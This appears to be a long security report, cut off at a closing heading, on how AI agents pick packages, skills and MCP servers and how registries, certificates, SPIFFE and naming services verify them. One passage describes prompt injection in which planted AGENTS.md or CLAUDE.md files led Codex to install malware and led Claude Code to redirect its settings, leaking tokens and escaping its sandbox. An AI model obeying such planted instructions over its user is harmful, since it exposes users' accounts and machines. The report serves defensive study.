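*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of how often models invent names for ordinary packages. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November 2026. A name counted as invented only if it was absent from the registries when the model produced it. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The open model in the 2026 group did about as well as the others.

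All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov suggests that the names overlap because the models probably learned from some of the same tutorials, which may refer to a package informally, and because they extend naming conventions to cases where those don't apply. Outsiders could not register four of the 104 names, which lay within a scope that an organisation owns.

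Attackers have made little use of this opportunity so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. Churilov accidentally left the list of names that all the models invented public for that whole period. This had no detectable effect on registrations, though the study was too small to detect anything except a steep rise. More troubling, at least 23 names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries have since removed.

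Rates are much higher for skills, which are newer. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 requests to 12 set-ups, some bare models and some full agents. On average, about 36% of the distinct names the set-ups recommended matched no skill in any registry or on GitHub. The rate was 29.4% for requests built from the description of an existing skill and 43.1% for real questions from developer forums. Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, so the right answer was to name none, which the instructions allowed. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name only once. Most of the models had also finished training before the standard format for skills came out in December 2025.

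Nearly all the set-ups had a web search and instructions to use it, so a lack of training data can't fully explain the invented names. Many of these names were based on a familiar product or a general capability, such as visual-studio-code or file-system-operations. A web search for either returns plenty of results, but these show only that the product or capability exists, not that anyone has published a skill under that name.

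Other obvious checks also fail. When Yuan and colleagues asked models whether a name was real, the answers were about as accurate as guessing. Typosquatting filters look for names close to existing ones, but the invented skill names were typically six character changes away from the nearest real skill. Such filters would work better for ordinary packages, since about half of the 104 names that Churilov's models shared were one character change away from a registered package.

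Checking whether a name exists in the registry catches every unclaimed name, but it stops working for a name once somebody registers it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for Python packages suggested by small models that run on a user's own computer. Of the 179 suggestions it flagged, 90 were for names already on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. Raj and Sahu describe these as squats and low-quality look-alikes, which goes further than their evidence. The detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to GitHub, so it could flag an honest package that was poorly documented. One name, pil, accounted for 36 of the 90 flags.

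For skills, the best defence was to search a catalogue of real ones first and have the model choose from the results. This cut the rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but largely because the agents often recommended nothing. Even the best-defended system named the correct skill only about one time in six. Catalogue entries also don't show who published a skill, so the model can choose an attacker's skill as soon as the catalogue includes it.

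## What registries and naming services verify

A catalogue can't keep out an attacker's entry unless somebody checks who submitted it. The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, makes this check. The MCP project launched it in September 2025 with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs its own directory. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026.

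Each entry in the registry has a name, a short description and either a pointer to the server's package on a site such as npm or the address of a remote server. The registry hosts no code.

### How a publisher obtains a name

Names in the registry begin with a domain name written backwards. AcmePay, which owns acmepay.example, could list its server as `example.acmepay/payments`. The part before the slash is the namespace, and AcmePay must prove that it controls the domain before it can publish there. Model Context Protocol's authentication guide describes the procedure:

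1. AcmePay creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. It publishes the public key on its domain. The key can go in a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, or in a file at a fixed location on AcmePay's website.
3. AcmePay logs in with the registry's publishing program, which signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key from acmepay.example and verifies the signature.
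5. If the signature is valid, AcmePay may publish under `example.acmepay/`.

A stranger can't edit AcmePay's DNS records or website, so this is good evidence that the publisher controls the domain.

A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub and receive a namespace such as `io.github.alice/`. GitHub organisations have namespaces too, but the registry now grants them only to an organisation's owners. It used to grant them to any member, who could then publish a server in the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one.

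For local servers, the registry also checks the package. According to Model Context Protocol's publishing tutorial, an npm package must contain its server's name, and that name must match the one in the registry entry. An attacker who can't edit AcmePay's package therefore can't list it under another name. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, carry a label for the same purpose. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in the label check. When the site hosting an image rejected the registry's request because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. An attacker could have used this to attach a server name to someone else's image, but not to alter the image. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which OSV rates as low severity.

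### What a client learns from a verified name

The owner of acme-pay.example can follow the same five steps. The owner puts a key on the hyphenated domain, signs the timestamp and receives `example.acme-pay/`. The registry is right to grant it because the applicant controls the domain.

A registry entry named `example.acme-pay/payments` shows that whoever controls acme-pay.example published it, but not whether the publisher is honest, what the server's code does or whether a better-known company has almost the same name. The procedure doesn't compare a new name with existing ones. Model Context Protocol's overview of the registry lists stricter rate limits, AI-based spam detection and community reporting as possible future measures against spam, but none of these is a test for similar names.

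The registry doesn't verify the server's address either. According to Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers*, publishers don't have to show that they control the address they list, whichever way they logged in. Several entries may list the same address, and a listing doesn't imply that the address's owner endorses it. Somebody with an ordinary GitHub account could therefore list the genuine mcp.acmepay.example under a name of their own. Payments through that entry would reach AcmePay until the entry's publisher released a new version with a different address. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one version, had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. The data don't distinguish hostile moves from routine changes of hosting company.

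Until November 2025, the registry required a remote server's address to match the publisher's namespace. *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (joelverhagen, 2025), a code change, dropped that rule and required only that the address use HTTPS. *The MCP Registry* (Lebedel, 2026), a guide from the software company StackOne, still tells readers that a server must run on its verified domain, and gives this as a reason for choosing a domain namespace.

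A host could make the comparison itself by reversing the namespace into a domain name and checking that the server's address belongs to that domain. This would catch a GitHub user's entry that points to AcmePay's server, but it would also reject honest publishers who use a GitHub name or rent space on another company's domain. It would still accept the look-alike, because its name and address both belong to acme-pay.example.

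A host also cannot use the registry to check a server's tools. None of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one.

### Moderation, scanning and preview status

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy or insecure, or that do the same thing as another server. In their moderation policy, they advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

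Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbids publishers from falsely implying that a third party is affiliated with their server, and at launch Model Context Protocol (2025) invited users to report servers that impersonate legitimate services. But somebody has to notice and report an impersonator, which can collect payments in the meantime. Even after the maintainers mark its entry as deleted, the details usually remain available through the registry's programming interface, and each directory that copied the entry decides whether to drop it.

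The maintainers leave code scanning to package sites such as npm and to the directories that draw on the registry. This gives at least two parties a chance to inspect a local server's code. A remote server may have no public package for npm to scan, which leaves only the directories to check it. AcmePay and its look-alike are both remote. A directory that connected to the look-alike and read its tool list would find an exact copy of AcmePay's harmless-looking definitions.

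At the end of November 2026, the registry was still in preview, with a warning that its data might be reset. Model Context Protocol's charter for the registry working group, adopted in April, lists a stable release of the programming interface but no target date. Under the charter, choosing between servers for users is outside the group's scope. The maintainers expect other directories to copy the registry's entries, add ratings or checks, and pass them on to hosts, which aren't meant to read the registry directly. What a user sees, including whether the verified name appears, therefore depends on the directory.

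### Open and curated directories

Many directories accept submissions from anyone or collect entries automatically, as the FakeGit listings showed. UpGuard (2026) tried to count possible look-alikes in four places where people find MCP servers. It took 43 brand names from verified servers and searched for them among the unverified ones. For each official server, it found 3 to 15 unverified servers with the same brand in the name. In total, such servers made up 10% to 16% of all listings.

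UpGuard, which sells a service that monitors for brand impersonation, calls these servers look-alikes, but the search counted matching names and didn't test whether anyone intended to deceive. Developers often write connectors for products they use, and a connector for HubSpot will usually have HubSpot in its name. The figures are better evidence of how hard it is to identify the official server. One search found nine remote HubSpot servers, all in use, and HubSpot provided only one of them.

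Li and Gao (2025) studied 67,057 servers across six directories and package sites in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. They trace part of the security problem to directories that don't vet the information publishers submit. An attacker can therefore register a name that resembles a genuine server's, such as `github-mcp` to imitate `github`.

Li and Gao also describe how a genuine listing can become false. Many directories only link to a project's GitHub page and don't check later that the same person still controls it. If the developer deletes or renames the account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name, and the directory's link then leads to the attacker's code. Kraishan found 2,548 entries in the official registry whose repository links no longer worked. Some of those repositories may have become private, and hosts install a server from its package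 or address, not from this link. But a user who followed the link to inspect the code after an attacker had claimed the name would be reading the attacker's version.

A directory can keep out most look-alikes by admitting very few servers. In April 2026, GitHub's curated registry had 57 entries, all from established providers, while the open directory MCP.so had more than 17,000. Smithery, another large directory, puts an official badge on verified vendors' servers, and 8% of the 847 servers UpGuard sampled had one. The badge helps only if people look for it. When UpGuard searched Smithery for GitHub servers, the most used one ran code from an individual's account, although GitHub's own server appeared in the same results.

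Some entry requirements do less than others to prevent impersonation. Anthropic's directory policy requires remote servers that need a login to use OAuth with certificates from recognised authorities. The operator of a look-alike service at acme-pay.example could meet that requirement in an afternoon. To keep the service out, someone has to check whether the applicant is the payment company users expect.

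### The Agent Name Service

Several groups want to build naming and verification into the internet's existing domain name system, so that agents depend less on any one catalogue. The best-known proposal is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which covers agents and the services they call. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed names with six parts, including the provider, capability and version, such as `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. Such a name is only as reliable as the decision about who may call itself AcmeCorp. Huang and colleagues suggested leaving that decision to a new governing body similar to ICANN, which coordinates domain names, but no such body exists for agents.

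Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, avoid the problem by using domain names that people already own. Version 1.0.0 of AcmePay's server would be `ans://v1.0.0.mcp.acmepay.example`. Registration works like this:

1. AcmePay sends a registration authority its domain, the version, at least one endpoint and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that AcmePay controls the domain, using the automated procedure by which websites already obtain certificates.
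3. AcmePay receives an identity certificate for the full name, version included. It also needs an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which it can obtain through the authority or supply itself.
4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log, a public ledger built so that anyone can detect an altered or deleted entry.

A client that wants to pay through AcmePay looks up the domain in DNS and chooses how much to verify. At Bronze, the lowest level, it relies on certificates alone. At Silver, it also compares the server's certificate with a fingerprint of it that AcmePay has published in DNS. At Gold, it also obtains proof that the registration is in the log. Each level makes it harder for an outsider to pose as the owner of acmepay.example.

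Courtney and colleagues introduce their design with a case much like the payment example. A company's agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and an attacker has registered a similar domain with a valid certificate. They object that the certificate proves control of the domain but not that the domain belongs to the right organisation. But the minimum ANS registration doesn't prove this either. The operator of acme-pay.example has a domain, a version number and an endpoint, and can request a certificate, so the look-alike could qualify for Gold.

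A registration can include an optional Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company or other organisation that stays the same whatever domain the organisation uses. A host that already had AcmePay's code could detect that the look-alike's was missing or different.

ANS offers more protection if AcmePay sells its domain to a stranger. The authority repeats its domain check at every renewal and new version, but the new owner would pass it. A monitoring service also tracks the ownership details held by the domain's registrar, and a new operator who registers under a different provider number triggers a conflict. Once the authority detects a change of control, it must revoke the old registration and record this in the log, but it might not detect a buyer who leaves the old details in place.

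GoDaddy, the domain name seller where Courtney works, already runs a registry on this design. TechAfrica News' *GoDaddy Launches Agent Name Service to Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026) reported the launch in February, and GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists MCP as a supported protocol. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard. The design has less standing at the IETF, where Courtney and colleagues submitted the April draft as individuals and no working group had adopted it. The draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026 unless they renewed it.

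### DNS-AID

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), which the network company Infoblox supports, puts more of the information in DNS. An agent looks up a name and receives a record with the service's endpoint and connection details. DNS-AID requires DNSSEC, whose signatures let the agent confirm that the record came from the domain's owner and that nobody altered it on the way. Another record lets the agent check the server's certificate.

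Courtney and colleagues regard DNS-AID as a way to find out where to connect and ANS as a way to decide whether to trust the service there. The sponsors of the two approaches, Infoblox and GoDaddy, similarly called them complementary in a joint announcement, which MEA Tech Watch's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards for AI Agent Discovery* (2026) carried in May. The approaches overlap because both tie a service to a domain and both can use DNS to check its certificate.

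Both also need several lookups before an agent can connect. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single DNS reply could hold everything the agent needs. They work for Verisign, which runs the directory of .com domains and would benefit from wider use of DNS. They estimated sizes from 119,757 published service addresses and the code of thousands of MCP servers. A fairly long address, a generous list of tool names and a protocol label came to 609 bytes. The DNSSEC signature added 296, the certificate's fingerprint 35 and the packaging of the message 86. The total of 1,026 bytes is within the 1,232 that operators recommend so that networks can deliver a reply in one piece. An agent could therefore receive an address and the means of checking it together, without an extra lookup that might lead a hurried developer to skip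 the check.

Seethiraju and colleagues start after an agent has selected a service. An agent that has selected the look-alike acme-pay.example has already made its mistake by then. The owner of that domain can sign its records too, so the agent would receive authentic directions to the look-alike.

### Company registries and allowlists

A server's absence from an open registry isn't grounds for suspicion, because many legitimate operators never apply to be listed. A company can be stricter by keeping an allowlist, its own list of approved servers, and having its software refuse to connect to any others. If the small firm in the payment example lists mcp.acmepay.example, its software will refuse to call mcp.acme-pay.example because that address isn't on the list, even if nobody notices the hyphen.

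The official registry doesn't accept servers on private networks, so companies that want to list such servers need a private registry. The MCP project publishes a standard programming interface that lets a host read a company's private registry the same way it reads a public one.

A list doesn't block anything by itself. *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes most registries as static catalogues and recommends adding a gateway, a program that stands between hosts and servers and can refuse a call. The article appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which sells gateways, but the point is sound, because a company's list is only a recommendation if developers can still type any address into a code editor's settings. A host that enforces the list itself would also work. Either way, the list should record the exact endpoint as well as the registry name, because a publisher can move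 the name to another address. Some companies also approve individual tools.

Someone has to keep a list of approved servers up to date. Stacklok's *Registry criteria*, the rules for a vendor's curated registry, combine automated scoring with manual reviews and regular re-evaluation. Kraishan's census counted 37,160 updates in less than a year across the 8,900 servers with more than one version, about four each. A firm that approved 50 such servers would have around 200 updates a year to review, and roughly half the servers would at some point change their advertised description, package or address. Scoring can reduce the work, but popularity is a poor substitute for a review, since Kraishan found that servers with more GitHub stars were only slightly less likely to have a serious security weakness.

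Curation also limits developers' choice of tools. UpGuard argues that developers go to Smithery or MCP.so before GitHub's curated registry because the tools they need aren't among its 57 entries. It offers no usage figures, but the claim is consistent with the unlisted servers that Canale and Soulis describe. A company that takes weeks to approve a useful server gives its developers a reason to run it on a personal machine, where the gateway can't monitor it. The wait is justified for a tool that can send money, but the company might reasonably accept a lighter review for one that only reads public weather data.

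An allowlist also leaves the decision to a few administrators, whose choices affect every employee who uses the list. An administrator can protect them all by calling AcmePay to confirm its address, but approving the hyphenated address by mistake sends them all to the look-alike.

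## Endpoint addresses, certificates and workload identities

A registry or an allowlist gives the host an address. The host must then verify that the machine answering there is entitled to use that address. For a remote server, the host relies on the same certificate check as a web browser.

### What happens when the host connects

Suppose the firm's host has mcp.acmepay.example in its settings. Before it sends the `send_payment` call, it opens a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind every web address that starts with https. Older texts call it SSL. The main steps are:

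1. The host asks DNS for the numerical network address of mcp.acmepay.example.
2. It contacts the machine at that address and states which name it wants.
3. The machine sends a certificate containing one or more domain names, a public key and an expiry date, all signed by an organisation known as a certificate authority.
4. The host looks for a chain of signatures leading from that certificate to an authority in its trust root, often through one or two intermediate authorities.
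5. The host checks the dates and compares the name in its settings with the names in the certificate.
6. The machine signs a record of the exchange with its private key, and the host verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate.
7. Both sides encrypt everything that follows, including the tool call.

An attacker who controls the office Wi-Fi can falsify the DNS answer and send the host to another machine, but the connection will still fail. If that machine presents AcmePay's certificate, which is public, it can't produce the signature without AcmePay's private key. If it presents its own certificate, the name won't match.

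A successful check therefore confirms that the host has reached the endpoint it addressed, even if an attacker controls the network. The host needs no earlier contact with AcmePay, because the trust root comes with the operating system or the host's own software.

### How the look-alike gets its certificate

Most web certificates are domain-validated, which means that the authority tested only whether the applicant controls the domain. The operator of the look-alike can get one as follows, usually with a program that handles the whole procedure:

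1. The operator asks an authority for a certificate for mcp.acme-pay.example.
2. The authority replies with a random code.
3. The operator publishes a response containing that code at a fixed location on the server, or publishes a value derived from it in the domain's DNS records.
4. The authority retrieves the response, from several points on the internet so that an attacker who controls one network can't easily fake it.
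5. The operator sends a public key, and the authority signs a certificate that binds the key to the name.

Getting a certificate for mcp.acme-pay.example can take less than a minute, and authorities such as Let's Encrypt issue them for free. The authority doesn't ask for a company name, and the certificate doesn't contain one, so it proves that the holder controls that domain, but not that the holder is AcmePay. A host configured with that address will connect without an error.

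The certificate authority checks only that an applicant controls the domain, so someone other than AcmePay could also get a certificate for its genuine name. An attacker who breaks into AcmePay's DNS account for an hour can pass the check for mcp.acmepay.example and receive a certificate that hosts will accept. Someone who buys the domain can get one legitimately.

A look-alike may not need its own domain. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes how developers commonly put MCP servers on hosting platforms that give each customer a name under a shared domain, such as vercel.app or hf.space. A certificate for acmepay-payments.vercel.app would show only that the connection had reached the platform's service for that name, and anyone might have opened the account. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. If a platform lets a new customer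 take an abandoned name, a host with the old address will reach a stranger's server, and the certificate will be valid.

Public certificate authorities routinely record the certificates they issue in public logs, which Padilla searched to find MCP servers. AcmePay could watch the same logs for names that resemble its own, and might learn of mcp.acme-pay.example before any customer connects to it.

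### Where software checks less than a browser

Browser makers have spent many years repairing their certificate checks, although some browsing agents switch off the warnings these checks produce. Other programs have a worse record. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues presented a range of programs with certificates that the programs should have refused. Some certificates were self-signed, and one was valid but issued for an unrelated domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Many programs connected anyway and sent their secrets, including Chase bank's Android app and the code that Amazon and PayPal supplied to online shops for transmitting payment details.

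The underlying encryption libraries were mostly correct, but developers had misunderstood their options. To turn on the name comparison, one Amazon library set an option to `true`, but the option took a number, and the full check was 2. The software treated `true` as 1, which disabled the protection. A widely used Java interface silently skipped the name comparison unless the calling program had filled in a particular field. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the program still connects normally to every genuine server. Other developers had turned the checks off on purpose, for example during testing.

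AcmePay's look-alike would be much more dangerous if a client didn't check that the name in a server's certificate matched the address it was connecting to. The look-alike's operator, if able to redirect traffic, could then use the certificate for the hyphenated domain to impersonate mcp.acmepay.example itself. The firm could pay through the wrong server even with the right address in its settings.

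The usual web libraries for JavaScript and Python now check both the chain and the name unless a developer turns the checks off, so a new MCP client probably gets this right by default. But developers still replace the standard checks with faulty ones. *Okara* (2026) found such code in 3,944 Android apps. Some of it skipped validation completely, and some checked only the certificate's dates or looked for expected text in it, which an attacker could include in a self-signed certificate.

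There appears to be no comparable count for MCP clients. *MCP-38* lists clients that accept any certificate among its threats, and notes that MCP's older web transport didn't require certificate validation. A client could therefore follow the old rules and still be unsafe, but this doesn't show that many clients are unsafe. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper validation of certificate with host mismatch in Claude Desktop* (2026) describes a related error in a feature that let users work on a remote machine. An attacker on a nearby network could intercept and alter the session. The feature used SSH rather than TLS, so the error isn't evidence about MCP connections.

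Coding agents now write much of the software that opens connections, and they can repeat the old mistakes. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and the older open model Llama 3.3 to write Java programs for 12 security tasks. Three tasks involved opening a TLS connection, comparing the name and validating the certificate. When the request didn't mention security, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's usable programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained at least one known mistake. These rates cover all 12 tasks, most of which concerned encryption, keys and similar matters, so the rate for TLS alone could differ. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results may understate what a coding agent can do when it plans and tests its work.

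GPT-5.5 made none of the known mistakes in 1,016 usable programs when the researchers described such mistakes with each request. They took the descriptions from the same list they used to grade the programs. The result shows that the model can avoid mistakes that someone has described to it, which is useful to a company that knows which mistakes to describe.

Developers who use an assistant don't reliably supply that knowledge. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals each completed one security task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to open a TLS connection. Copilot made the code more likely to work, but not significantly more secure. Only two developers explicitly raised security in their prompts, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess it. Copilot was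 running GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, but a better model wouldn't necessarily lead more developers to ask about security.

A local server presents no certificate. If it forwards payments to AcmePay over the internet, it opens the TLS connection itself, using whatever checks its developer included. The host can't verify from the response whether the server checked a certificate. Georgiev and colleagues found many of their bugs in intermediate layers like this, where the main application's developers couldn't easily see or fix them.

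### Addresses that an attacker can change

Even a perfect certificate check compares the certificate only with the address the host intends to use, which usually comes from a settings file. Anyone who can edit that file can send the host to another domain, where the check will pass.

An attacker may be able to get the agent to change the address it connects to. Claude Code reads the address of its own model service from a setting, so that companies can route requests through a gateway they control. According to Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026), Claude Code sends every request to whatever address the setting contains, without asking the user again. The requests carry the user's sign-in token, a credential that keeps the user logged in.

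Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes how an attacker might get that setting changed. Coding agents look in the folder where they start for a file that developers write to explain a project, named AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. An attacker's web page can save a file with that name to the Downloads folder without a click, containing whatever the attacker wrote. Operating systems block unapproved programs from the internet, but they don't block plain text. An agent that later starts in that folder may treat the file as its user's instructions.

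Forever found a file on a customer's computer that was written for Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but told the agent to install a malicious package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex installed the package in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. The file presented their server as a company's internal gateway and contained instructions to save the server's address in the settings. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it followed the instructions in about half of the runs. The server then received the user's sign-in token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

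These tests redirected the agent's messages to its model rather than a call to a tool. This can do more damage than a false payment service because a server that takes the model's place can choose the agent's actions. Forever's server could tell the agent to run commands outside its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain them. In most cases, this could happen only once Claude Code next started in the same folder. In about a fifth of tests, the planted file also led the agent to start a helper, which connected to the false server immediately and let the researchers run code in the same session.

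Tool calls have the same weakness, because hosts commonly keep MCP server addresses in settings files too. Adding one character changes mcp.acmepay.example to mcp.acme-pay.example. *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* (Underhill, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers intercepted Claude Code's MCP connections and stole the tokens that gave it access to outside services.

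Developers can change how a host handles addresses even if agents continue to obey instructions files. Forever's researchers therefore go too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instructions file in its folder is working as designed. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits if the makers of agents can't solve the problem. An update fixed an earlier flaw, recorded in GitLab's advisory database, in which a settings file in a downloaded project could redirect Claude Code's requests before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Check Point Research described how attackers could steal access credentials through Claude Code's project files.

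A host could keep service addresses where the agent can't write to them and require the user to enter any change. An allowlist enforced at a gateway would also stop redirected calls, whatever the settings file contains. Both measures make agents less convenient, since many people want an agent to set up its own connections. Until hosts adopt them, users can avoid starting agents in Downloads, which about half of Forever's customers do. These customers are companies, so the share among individual users is probably smaller.

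### Pinned keys, private authorities and mutual TLS

A host that has dealt with a service before can require more than a valid certificate for the right name.

The host can also pin the service's key, which means recording AcmePay's public key and refusing any other, even one that a recognised authority has certified for mcp.acmepay.example. This stops an attacker who has taken over AcmePay's DNS, and it would expose a stranger who bought the domain without the keys. But if AcmePay routinely replaces its key, payments stop until the firm updates the host's record. Browsers once supported pinning for websites but dropped it, partly because a site could accidentally lock out its own visitors. AcmePay can reduce this risk by giving customers a spare public key in advance. Pinning is worth the trouble for a service that moves money, provided the first key was genuine.

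A company can also run its own certificate authority for its internal servers. In the public system, any authority in the host's trust root can generally certify any domain, so one careless authority can put every domain at risk. With a private authority, the company's administrators decide who gets a certificate, and the operator of acme-pay.example can't apply. The host must accept only this authority for internal names, because adding it to the public ones makes the check no stricter than before.

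In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the host presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key, so AcmePay can verify which customer is calling. The host still checks AcmePay in the same way. A look-alike could ask for the host's certificate, accept whatever it received and continue the connection. But, as with a passkey, it couldn't relay the host's proof to the real AcmePay, because the signature is valid only for that one connection.

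Mutual TLS also requires each agent, or the host that runs it, to have its own certificate. Few companies are ready for this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

### SPIFFE identities for running programs

Administrators can't reasonably issue certificates by hand when a company starts and stops thousands of programs a day. The Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for issuing them automatically. It gives each workload, meaning a running program or service, an identity that other workloads can verify. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and related IETF work the most mature option for authenticating agents.

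AcmePay's payment server might have this identifier:

`spiffe://acmepay.example/payments/mcp-server`

The part before the first single slash, acmepay.example, is the trust domain, which covers all the workloads that one authority vouches for. AcmePay's administrators choose the rest. SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, issues the certificate in these steps:

1. An administrator registers the identifier and describes the program entitled to it, such as a particular container image running under a particular system account.
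2. A SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on. It can do this with a document signed by the cloud company that owns the machine.
3. The payment server starts and asks the local component for an identity. It doesn't need a password or a stored key.
4. The component asks the operating system, or the software that manages the containers, what the program is. It compares the answer with the registered description.
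5. If they match, the central server signs a certificate containing the identifier. It is typically valid for about an hour, and the component obtains a new one before it expires.

When another AcmePay program connects to the payment server, it verifies the server's certificate with the trust domain's public keys and compares the identifier with the one it expects. With mutual TLS, the server checks the caller in the same way.

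An authority can revoke a stolen certificate before it expires, but Georgiev and colleagues found that most of the non-browser programs they examined never checked for revocation. A short lifetime limits the harm even to these programs, because a thief who copies a one-hour certificate and its key can use them for an hour at most.

SPIFFE can also keep unregistered services out of a company's internal traffic. If an employee starts an unapproved copy of the payment server on a laptop, SPIRE finds no matching registration and issues no certificate, so other programs refuse to connect. But SPIRE checks only the properties the administrator registered, so an approved program that contains malicious code still receives a valid certificate. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about agents, since checking which process is running can't guarantee what it will do next.

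This works because one organisation controls both ends of the connection. Its administrators know which programs should be running, register them, and install the trust domain's public keys on the machines that need to verify those programs.

### Companies that have never dealt with each other

The small firm in the payment example doesn't have AcmePay's SPIFFE keys and doesn't know which identifier to expect. It can't rely on the name in the identifier either, because no central body assigns trust domain names. The operator of the look-alike could set up a SPIRE server and issue certificates for `spiffe://acmepay.example/payments/mcp-server`, and only the keys would distinguish them from AcmePay's certificates.

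SPIFFE therefore allows federation, in which separate trust domains exchange public keys. AcmePay publishes its keys at a web address, and the firm's administrator enters that address and the name of AcmePay's trust domain. The firm's software then fetches the keys and keeps them up to date. It can authenticate the address using an ordinary web certificate or keys that AcmePay supplied earlier by another route.

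If the firm relies on an ordinary web certificate, the arrangement again depends on domain validation. An administrator who enters an address at acme-pay.example will receive the look-alike's keys over a valid connection. Supplying the keys by another route avoids this, but it requires an existing relationship. Two banks can exchange keys when they sign a contract, but a firm that wants to pay one invoice is unlikely to do so.

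The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing common formats for workloads to identify themselves across different systems, including when a gateway ends one TLS connection and opens another. A related proposal for agents, the AIMS draft, combines existing standards into one architecture. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April 2026 that it was an individual submission to the group with unfinished security sections. Common formats would let AcmePay and the firm read each other's credentials, but the firm would still have to decide whose signature to accept.

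Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, offer one answer. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority for its agents, and the organisations agree to accept one another's authorities, so no single authority stands above them all. Each authority may vouch only for its own organisation. When a request arrives, the receiving organisation checks the following:

- the signature belongs to an authority in the federation;
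- that authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate;
- the certificate matches the key that signed the request;
- the certificate is still valid and nobody has revoked it.

Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations and ran their attacks between two of them. With the federation check, the system stopped every attempt to use a certificate from an outside authority and every attempt by a member authority to vouch for another organisation. Without the check, it still stopped 56% of the attempts to use an outside certificate, because the agent's model sometimes refused the request by itself. But an attacker who swapped the agent's model or edited its instructions kept the same key and certificate, so the design needed separate checks to detect these changes.

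The design protects a service from false callers, whereas the firm needs protection from a false service. The same certificate rules could provide that protection, but the simulation didn't test this. It also ran in a single process, so the results don't show how well the system would work with real networks and administrators.

The rules also apply only after an organisation has joined the federation. Nguyen and Husain leave vetting to an earlier stage that they did not test, so somebody must still investigate each applicant. A firm can do its own vetting on a small scale by taking AcmePay's domain from a signed contract and entering it in the host's settings. An ordinary domain-validated certificate is then enough to keep the look-alike out, as long as nobody changes the settings and AcmePay keeps control of its domain.

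## How models choose between tools with similar names, descriptions and schemas

Suppose the firm's administrator copies mcp.acmepay.example from a contract into the host's settings. A coding agent later finds mcp.acme-pay.example in a directory and adds that too. Each server has a valid certificate for its own domain, so the host connects to both. Both servers offer a tool called `send_payment`, and the host includes both tools in the list it gives the model. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay an invoice, both connections have passed every check, but the model still has to choose which server receives the payment.

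An agent chooses a tool while it works, by reading the text each server provides about itself. An ordinary payment program doesn't make this choice, because its developer wrote the provider's address into the code. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues make this contrast in *MCP-DPT* (2026), an analysis of where to place defences in MCP systems. Software usually validates a fixed interface, whereas in MCP a description in ordinary language helps determine what happens next.

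### Names that collide by accident

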